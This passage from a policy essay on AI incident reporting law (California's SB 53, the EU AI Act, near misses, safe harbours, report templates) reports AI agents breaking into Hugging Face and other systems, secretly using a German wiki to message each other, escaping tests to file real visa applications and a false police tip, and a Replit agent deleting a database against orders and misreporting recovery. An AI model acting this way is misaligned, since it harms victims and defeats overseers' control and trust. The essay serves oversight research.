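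| It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hardest to show, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured |

The falsified transcripts, which became public later, make the first condition easier to meet. The third is still difficult, because a break-in at a platform for sharing models is far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law is meant to address. But agents that can break in without human direction might do far more damage to a hospital or a power company.

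At first, only OpenAI had the details needed to tell whether the break-in showed such a risk. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require a company to have it before deciding whether to report. Their objection seems right, because a developer that is unsure about the risk can decide that the clause does not apply, and officials may never learn enough to disagree.

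The law also applies only to models above its computing threshold. *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, a proposal from the legal research group LawAI, notes that public data do not show whether the unreleased model exceeded it. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold could do the same damage without being covered by the law.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would probably not apply either if the break-in happened again in 2027. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition.

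### Why the EU received a report

The EU's AI Act, read literally, might not have required a report either. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch go through the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record pointed to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves "serious harm to property", but property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

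The case for reporting comes from two documents that interpret the Act. The European Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" to the definition. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and Bastians and Herbosch infer that the definition covers breaches by a model as well as attacks on one. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

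Neither document binds a court. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that the Act's own definition does not cover a cyberattack without physical damage, though it would be arguing against the Commission, which enforces these rules.

A second difficulty was that the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the unreleased model, which was chiefly responsible, was "not intended for public release". But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report on the unreleased model too, because a report without it would have left out the main cause.

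If the same incident happened again with all the agents running on an unreleased model, the damage to Hugging Face would be the same, but the developer could argue that it had no duty to report it. Bastians and Herbosch think the AI Office and the courts could still interpret the Act to cover such a case, since its purpose is to inform regulators about dangerous models. But a company might prefer the narrower interpretation, and the AI Office can hardly object to a missing report if it doesn't know about the incident.

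OpenAI did not report at least one other incident to the AI Office. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch suggest one possible explanation, which is that OpenAI interpreted its reporting duty narrowly.

### Can the EU act on what it learned?

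After OpenAI's report, the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Anthropic received a request because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

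Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches these events, because it exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays interviews from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

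The official's position is easier to defend in the Hugging Face case, where customers in the EU were affected, than in a case where an agent escapes into a system with no European users. That position would also leave the AI Office dependent on hearing about the escape.

By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

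### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself had informed the government.

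The applications hurt nobody, and the model does not seem to have deceived Anthropic, so California's definition would not cover them. They would also be hard to classify as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code. They do look like a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model left the practice environment and acted on a real government service without being instructed to. But that guidance is voluntary, and agencies published it only after Anthropic's disclosure.

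In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and informed the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Hoefer observes that such a case has several clocks, and at least three times matter here:

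- **The event:** the model sends the tip in July.
- **Detection:** Anthropic discovers the tip in late September.
- **Notification:** Anthropic tells the police in early October.

A reporting deadline usually limits only the time between detecting an incident and reporting it. California, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If its law had covered the false tip, the 15 days would have started in late September. Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, but the police would still have had a false lead in their files through the summer.

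New York's deadline can start before a developer has formally decided that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal review. But the early start does not help if nobody has looked at the logs. A developer with poor monitoring may find the deadlines easier to meet, because it discovers fewer reportable incidents.

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 15-day deadline could have shortened the delay, provided that the law covered the incident and required notice to the Australian government. California's deadline is for telling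 a state office, which may be of little use to a victim overseas.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a reasonable case that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI identified its agents within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, informed the AI Office and let METR investigate, although California's law required none of this. Its openness also seems to have encouraged others. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay from the newsletter harmoniousdiscourse, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic published an account of three on July 30, and Meta disclosed a similar escape at around the same time.

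But several incidents came to light in other ways, or only after a long wait:

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI identified its agents five days later |
| Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations | Anthropic searched its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki | Outside researchers found it |
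| OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI discovered it and told the Australian government a month later |
| Google Gemini's hacking of three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| Visa applications and the false police tip | Anthropic detected and disclosed them |

The Hugging Face case is limited evidence for voluntary disclosure because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward. OpenAI might well have come forward anyway, but nobody can tell from this case what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

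The German wiki is a better test, because the agents did little that a victim would notice. They used the site for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no monitoring caught this. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on September 5.

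OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived. It is unclear which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Filing anyway suggests that OpenAI was willing to disclose, but the public cannot tell whether it did so before outsiders found the problem.

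Companies also have reasons to stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced questions from the EU and, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report, demands for documents from the US Federal Trade Commission. A competitor that had a similar incident but didn't disclose it publicly would have avoided much of this scrutiny.

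Members of the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, told the Commission that many incidents may be going unreported. The known cases cannot show how many, but in some of them AI companies disclosed embarrassing incidents without a clear legal duty to do so. A government relying on such disclosures would have learned of some incidents late or from someone else.

### Proposals to change the rules

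On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

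This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", might also cover some failed attempts. But it would leave out the visa applications and the false police tip, since neither involved getting past security controls to reach confidential information. The German wiki would probably not qualify either.

The request may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the executive Darren Kimura, who said competitors may find the cost of such safeguards harder to absorb. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The safeguards could be costly for OpenAI and still give it an advantage over competitors, but a commercial motive would not settle whether the proposed rules are good.

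State senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, blamed the law's narrow scope on Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original version.

Newsom responded on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which mentions AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. It directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers cases like the one involving Hugging Face. The order also revives the vetoed bill's idea of a "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

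California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit concerns an incident that, according to state officials, OpenAI did not have to report to them. A legal nonprofit had already sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that case completely without merit.

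GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for the American states and the EU:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
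6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would remove the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. The third would allow an investigation like METR's without the company's consent, and the fourth and fifth would give investigators better evidence.

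None of the seven directly requires a company to look for incidents, although better tracing might help outsiders identify an agent's owner. LawAI's proposal for California would require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. They would also have to report some events even if no harm resulted, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own or getting around its developer's controls. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in without first judging whether it showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The duty to detect incidents would matter more in a case like the Philadelphia tip, where about two months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

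## Should reporting be voluntary or mandatory, and should it include near misses?

Most proposals that followed the Hugging Face break-in would require AI companies to report more. Whether a legal duty is the best way to learn about incidents depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, and identified seven choices a designer has to make. The table shows these choices for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and SB 53, California's reporting law.

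| Choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside groups, employees, companies, governments | Aviation workers, to NASA | Mainly developers, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm events |
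| Legal force | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Official review and a yearly summary |

Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People learn most from a report when an engineer at an AI company describes a mistake early and in detail, even when unsure what went wrong. But a regulator trying to hold the company accountable needs names, evidence and the power to punish, which gives the company a reason to have a lawyer edit the report first. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one like the FAA's for learning and a channel for citizens'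 complaints that can lead to audits.

### The case for a legal duty

A company that has harmed someone has a reason to keep quiet. Although the law required Cruise to file crash reports, it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and without the law it might have filed nothing. Wei and Heim add that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public.

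New York State requires hospitals to report certain kinds of harm to patients, and its system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state, according to Dixon and Frase, or about one for every 63 mandatory reports. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the law, because the voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But the difference in definitions would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

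New York also used its data to analyze operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and then introduced new procedures in 2001. The number of these operations fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although a drop this small could easily be chance.

Dixon and Frase's evidence from cars is weaker. The road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, and recorded 522 crashes in the two years after its 2021 reporting order. Because the first number counts investigations and the second counts reports, comparing them cannot show how much difference the order made.

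Lawmakers often write different reporting forms, although supporters of mandates also expect comparable data because a law can make everyone fill in the same form. More than half of American states base their mandatory hospital reporting on one national list of serious events, but some removed events from the list or rewrote it, which makes it hard to combine their figures. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies.

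### What a legal duty misses

Laws that require companies to file reports cannot easily make those reports candid. Wei and Heim warn that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues add in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a duty to disclose safety test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

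Someone inside the company also has to decide that an event is reportable. An engineer who sees an agent use a password it should not have can call it an incident or fix it as an ordinary bug. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) reviewed reporting systems outside medicine and concluded that all reporting is voluntary to some extent.

A law has to define precisely what must be reported, because a company has to know when it is breaking the law. Voluntary systems can ask for more, including anything that worried the reporter. Barach and Small cite work by Tamuz suggesting that broad, ambiguous definitions of danger help people discover risks that existing definitions leave out.

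The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* favours mandates for clearly defined incidents and voluntary channels for most near misses. It warns that a broad mandate would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in narrow mandates, but its concern about volume is reasonable.

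Voluntary reporting depends on people being willing to report. Pilots who report get protection from penalties, but most railroads declined to offer their workers similar protection. In American healthcare, a federal network for voluntary reports had only 103 registered providers when Dixon and Frase wrote, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs the network warns that the network's data cannot show how common incidents are. The AI companies with the worst safety practices may well be the least likely to report voluntarily.

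### CSET's hybrid

In their report for CSET, Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Companies would have to report only serious incidents that meet a set definition. One federal framework would set minimum requirements for all reports, and each agency could adapt these requirements to its field. They also think a voluntary option might reduce resistance to the mandate.

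The hybrid addresses the main weakness of each channel. The mandate requires companies to report deaths they would rather not disclose, and the voluntary channel can collect near misses. The public can report harms that lawmakers did not foresee, as the families of people with chatbot delusions might have done in early 2025. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which airlines must report accidents and ASRS collects reports of less serious events.

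Events are difficult to handle when they are reported voluntarily but also fall under a mandatory rule. Suppose an engineer voluntarily reports that an AI agent got past its restrictions, and the company turns out to have been legally required to report the same event. If the regulator can use the engineer's report to prove that the company missed its deadline, engineers will soon stop sending reports. But if the regulator can't use it, a company could gain protection by filing a "voluntary" report about something it had to disclose anyway. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) avoids this problem by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection.

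### When does it pay to stay silent?

A simple model shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a company cares only about money. It reports an incident if

**p × S > C**

Here p is the chance that someone discovers the incident if the company stays silent, S is the company's loss if that happens, and C is the legal and commercial cost of reporting. The figures below are illustrative, except for SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

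Suppose reporting an incident would cost the company $5 million, with $3 million in lawsuits and fines and $2 million in lost customers. If the only cost of silence is a single SB 53 penalty, the company never reports, because it would pay only $1 million even if it were certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to change its decision.

This is too pessimistic, because a company that gets caught usually has to pay for the incident as well. It loses the $5 million it was trying to avoid, the $1 million penalty and perhaps another $4 million from the lost trust of customers and regulators. That makes S $10 million, so the company reports if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

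| Situation | p | S | p × S | C | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty is the only cost of silence | 10% | $1m | $0.1m | $5m | No |
| Discovery also brings the other costs | 10% | $10m | $1m | $5m | No |
| Employees may blow the whistle | 40% | $10m | $4m | $5m | No |
| A victim will probably notice | 70% | $10m | $7m | $5m | Yes |
| Employees may blow the whistle, and a safe harbour removes the legal cost of reporting | 40% | $10m | $4m | $2m | Yes |

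The 40% figure assumes that outsiders discover one incident in ten and that an employee discloses a third of the rest (1 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.4). In the last row, whistleblowers and the safe harbour together achieve what neither whistleblowers nor the $1 million penalty achieves alone. The safe harbour must apply only to companies that report, because protecting companies that don't would also reduce the cost of staying silent.

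The Hugging Face break-in resembles the fourth row, because the victim had already announced the attack. The takeover of a dormant German wiki by OpenAI's agents is closer to the second row, because hardly anyone was there to complain.

A much larger penalty would also work. The EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion is $600 million. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $60 million, far more than the $5 million cost of reporting. But a company that expects a much smaller fine would still be tempted not to report.

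The model leaves out honesty, but some managers would report even when it leaves the company worse off, because they think it is right. It also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, although a company can lower it by keeping fewer logs or not looking for incidents. Larger penalties make this more tempting, which is a good reason to combine them with duties to detect incidents and preserve data, as LawAI and GovAI have proposed.

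Kolt and colleagues suggest two other incentives. Developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The scheme could also share safety information only with developers that contribute some, so that they benefit from reporting.

### Could a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour limits how regulators or courts can use a report against whoever filed it. Kolt and colleagues propose modelling one for AI on those in environmental and financial regulation. Some evidence suggests that legal protection matters to individuals. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

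One objection to granting full immunity for reporting is that it would benefit careless companies. Suppose a developer skips a standard test to release an agent a week earlier, and the agent deletes a hospital's records. If the developer gets full immunity by reporting this the same day, the hospital cannot recover its losses, and the developer learns that it can skip tests as long as it reports the harm afterwards.

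Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. A regulator would be barred from using the developer's own account as evidence, but could still act on a complaint from the hospital. The law could also deny protection to reckless companies and those that fail to fix the problem, or waive only the regulator's fine and leave victims free to sue. A safe harbour may also expose more negligence than it excuses if nobody would otherwise learn about the skipped test.

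These limits make a safe harbour fairer but less attractive to companies. If victims' lawsuits account for $2.5 million of the $3 million in legal costs in the example, a safe harbour that still allows those lawsuits reduces the cost of reporting only to $4.5 million. The company in the last row of the table would then stay silent again. GovAI's recommendation to test safe harbours first therefore seems wise.

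Protecting people who report is easiest to justify for near misses, because there is no victim who could lose a legal claim. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

### How common are near misses?

Near misses often have the same causes as accidents, so they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Barach and Small add that they show what prevented the harm. Near misses are also said to be far more common than accidents, but the evidence for this comes mostly from hospitals and is weaker than it looks.

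Wei and Heim quote hospital figures in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor harm and less than 1% caused major harm. These figures add up to slightly more than 100% and do not match the original study. In *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI*, Mansouri, Aran and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,290 incident reports from one medical centre. About 75% involved no harm, 24% involved temporary or minor harm, and 0.8% involved major harm or death. Most reported incidents were still harmless, but the share was lower than Wei and Heim's figure.

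Many of these harmless incidents also did not come close to causing serious harm. The largest category was problems with test orders. Applied Radiology's *Improving quality* gives examples ranging from scheduling a scan for the wrong time to failing to check whether a patient had metal in their body, which can be very dangerous in an MRI scanner.

Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. Barach and Small had given the range as 3 to 300 times. Decades earlier, the safety researcher Heinrich had proposed a similar ratio of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that people came to call this ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate.

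Other hospital figures vary even more. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of 7,700 near misses for every serious accident. In *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center*, 37 of 27,315 reported events involving patients (about one in 738) were serious. But in *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, 145 of 200 incidents reported at a South African hospital had harmed the patient and only 19 were near misses.

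Staff at the South African hospital probably did not report most near misses, since it seems unlikely that injuries outnumbered them. *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* also found fewer near misses than other incidents, and suggests that staff find harmful events easier to identify and more important to report. In a survey of 2,200 operating room nurses in China, only 478 of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the previous year had formally reported one, according to *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. The ratios therefore depend on staff's reporting habits as well as on how dangerous the work is.

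There is little reason to expect any of these ratios to hold for AI. A nurse has to notice a near miss, but an AI company's software can log every dangerous request it blocks. If each of those counted, a popular chatbot could produce an enormous number of near misses. But when a chatbot slowly reinforces a delusion, there may never be a moment when someone visibly prevents the harm, and so no near miss to count. Common near misses may also have different causes from rare disasters. A company might learn little about preventing the theft of its model's weights from a thousand reports of agents that almost deleted the wrong file.

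### Who would read all the reports?

A post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimates the work that reporting creates at one large hospital in San Francisco. Staff file about 20,000 reports a year, and each takes about 20 minutes to write and 60 minutes to read and analyse. That adds up to 26,667 hours a year, which costs $1.6 million at $60 an hour.

The same assumptions give a rough idea of the work for AI. Suppose there are 100 reportable harm events a year, people report every near miss, and an analyst works 1,800 hours a year:

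| Near misses per harm event | Near-miss reports a year | Hours to read and analyse | Analysts needed | Cost, including writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300 | Less than one | $24,000 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 17 | $2.4 million |
| 7,700 | 770,000 | 770,000 | 428 | $62 million |

A government could easily afford 17 analysts, but 428 would amount to a large new agency. An hour may also be far too short for some AI cases, such as one involving the logs of hundreds of agents. A language model could sort the reports first, though someone would have to check that it did not discard important ones.

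Having to report every near miss may overwhelm the people who file reports before it overwhelms the analysts. A nurse quoted in *Fix and forget or fix and report* described grabbing the wrong bag of fluid, noticing and putting it back. The nurse said that if staff reported every such case, "we would drown in paperwork".

The San Francisco post proposes collecting reports of harm all year, but reports of most kinds of harmless error for only one month a year each, such as medication errors in January and falls in February. It estimates that this would at least halve the number of reports. In a reply, the chief medical officer of a hospital consortium argued that the burden was manageable in the 70 institutions using its system, because each unit's manager reviewed only two or three reports a week.

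AI regulators could borrow both ideas. Companies could review most near misses themselves, and a regulator could ask every company for one month's data on a particular kind, such as agents' attempts to reach the internet without permission. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory, while the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing. A narrow duty to report seems justified for the most serious near misses, such as an agent getting past its developer's controls, because companies would be most embarrassed to volunteer those.

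### Who should receive reports, and who should see them?

In the industries Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually receive mandatory reports, while agencies without the power to punish, such as NASA, tend to run systems designed for learning. Regulators can be reluctant to ask for reports that might make their work look bad. A hybrid system for AI would therefore probably need at least two recipients.

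People who report an incident should not have to work out which agency to contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports about environmental damage, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. An AI reporting centre could do the same. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients for incidents in their fields. They want any recipient to have the technical skill to understand a report, the authority to act on it, enough independence to act impartially, and enough security to prevent leaks.

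NASA's analysts can ask pilots follow-up questions about their reports, which would be impossible if the reports were anonymous. Barach and Small still see a case for anonymity in a new system, until people trust it and see results. Removing names protects an AI company less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of a test may reveal which one ran it. Kolt and colleagues would tell the government which developer filed a report but hide this from competitors and outside experts. The report could describe the dangerous behaviour without revealing the model's design or training data.

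However, when reports are secret, outsiders cannot check them as they can check reports of car crashes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish serious incidents under the company's name once it has fixed the flaw, and near misses only without names. This is because the public has the strongest claim to know about actual harm, and near-miss reports depend most on candour.

### What companies already share

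In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as hackers who try to access or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

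A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security, such as improving its own tests or safeguards. If one member discovers a new jailbreak, it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models. One airline failed to pass this kind of warning to another before the 1974 crash near Dulles. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements in its first year, but it gives no figures or specific cases. It is still exploring how to share information with governments.

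The agreement is deliberately narrow, so it is not much use for everyday harms such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. It also does not replace reporting to an authority. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none, though the companies may have had unpublished internal procedures.

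Some of them did promise to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed more than its standard level of protection. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not dealt with.

Anthropic and OpenAI also regularly publish misuse reports describing how scammers, hackers or propagandists tried to use their models and how the company stopped them. These reports are useful, but they mostly concern other people's wrongdoing, so a company risks much less by publishing them than by publishing an account of its own mistakes.

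In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Audits could make incidents harder to hide, but only if the auditors can see the companies' logs.

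## What should a report contain, and who should file it?

Three organisations, including the OECD and CSET, have published detailed proposals for what an AI incident form should contain. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for anyone who wants to report. The OECD started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, kept the ten that at least three of the schemes shared, and added 19 to fill gaps. CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists nine components for a mandatory system.

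The table uses the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a template for high-risk systems. The Commission published a second template in November 2025 for the largest general-purpose models, with fields that follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

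| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Times** | Date of first known occurrence | Start and end dates, duration of the harm | Start, end and detection, and when the company knew it had to report |
| **System** | Name and version, developer or deployer, task, level of autonomy | Documents describing the system, the model and the training data; purpose; existing safeguards | EU database number, name, purpose, serial and batch numbers, software version |
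| **Cause** | **How the AI was linked to the incident**; role of the model, training data or misuse | Technical factors and other factors | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report |
| **Harm** | **Type and severity**; amount | Type, plus several measures of severity | Eight categories, mostly from the AI Act, and a description |
| **People affected** | Groups such as children or workers | Users and non-users, number exposed, whether one group suffered more | Estimated number of users |

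The OECD requires only seven of its 29 criteria. Three are in bold in the table: the link to the AI system, the type of harm and its severity. The other four are a title, a description, supporting material and information about the person reporting. A valid report could therefore leave out the date, the country and the name of the AI system. This makes reporting easier for someone who knows only that "a chatbot" gave bad advice, but an analyst could hardly tell whether two such reports describe the same event.

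Dixon and Frase would require companies to provide the full set of components under a mandatory system, although they expect some information to emerge only later. The same fields would be optional in voluntary reports, and members of the public would fill in a shorter form covering what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances. The Commission's template does not mark any field as required, but some fields apply only to first reports or only to final ones.

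### Where the forms disagree

Sidhu and colleagues trace many of the differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. An analyst might be able to use CSET's technical documents to work out why a system failed. The Commission's template mainly identifies a product, so that an authority knows what to investigate.

The Commission's form has fields for serial and batch numbers, which suit physical products such as lifts better than chatbots, but no separate field for the language model inside a product. If ten companies built products on the same model and each reported one similar failure, an official reading the forms might see ten faulty products and miss the flaw they share. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose avoids this by requiring the model's name and version, with a separate entry for each system that may have contributed.

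A more serious problem is that the Commission's only field for numbers counts affected users and leaves out other people who are harmed. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable incident. The employer's staff use that software, so the rejected candidates would not be counted. A company could mention them in the description, but those figures would be hard to add up across many reports.

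Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's "end date" field could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal, and lets the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Two end dates would be better, one for the system and one for the harm, because a candidate rejected by faulty recruitment software may still not have a job after the software is fixed.

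### One deleted database on three forms

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. These details come mainly from Lemkin's public posts. Wei and Heim seem to be referring to the same case when they write that an AI system deleted "all of a company's code", which shows how easily details change in retelling.

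No law would have required a report on these forms, since a general coding tool is not normally a high-risk system in the EU. As an exercise, they might look like this:

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Times** | July 2025 | Deletion and recovery, both in July 2025 | The same dates, plus when Lemkin noticed and when Replit judged the case reportable |
| **System** | Replit's agent, writing software with high autonomy | The same, plus documents on the agent and its model; the only known safeguard was an instruction | Replit's agent and its software version; no batch number |
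| **Cause** | Direct cause | Technical: a destructive command. Other: the agent could change live data | Free text, such as "agent ignored an instruction" |
| **Harm** | Economic or property; "incident" | Economic; reversible and brief | Harm to property, if data counts as property |
| **People affected** | Business | One user, plus the people and companies in the records | One user |

The Commission's form would show one affected user, while CSET's would also include more than 2,000 people and companies whose records disappeared for a while. Both counts are correct. Most of the executives probably never noticed, but if the database had held patients' prescriptions, harm to the patients would have mattered far more than harm to the user.

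The severity rating would also depend on when someone filled in the form. Before the recovery, Lemkin might reasonably have chosen "serious incident" from the OECD's list. Afterwards, some people would call it a near miss, though Lemkin still lost time and work.

### What each party could know

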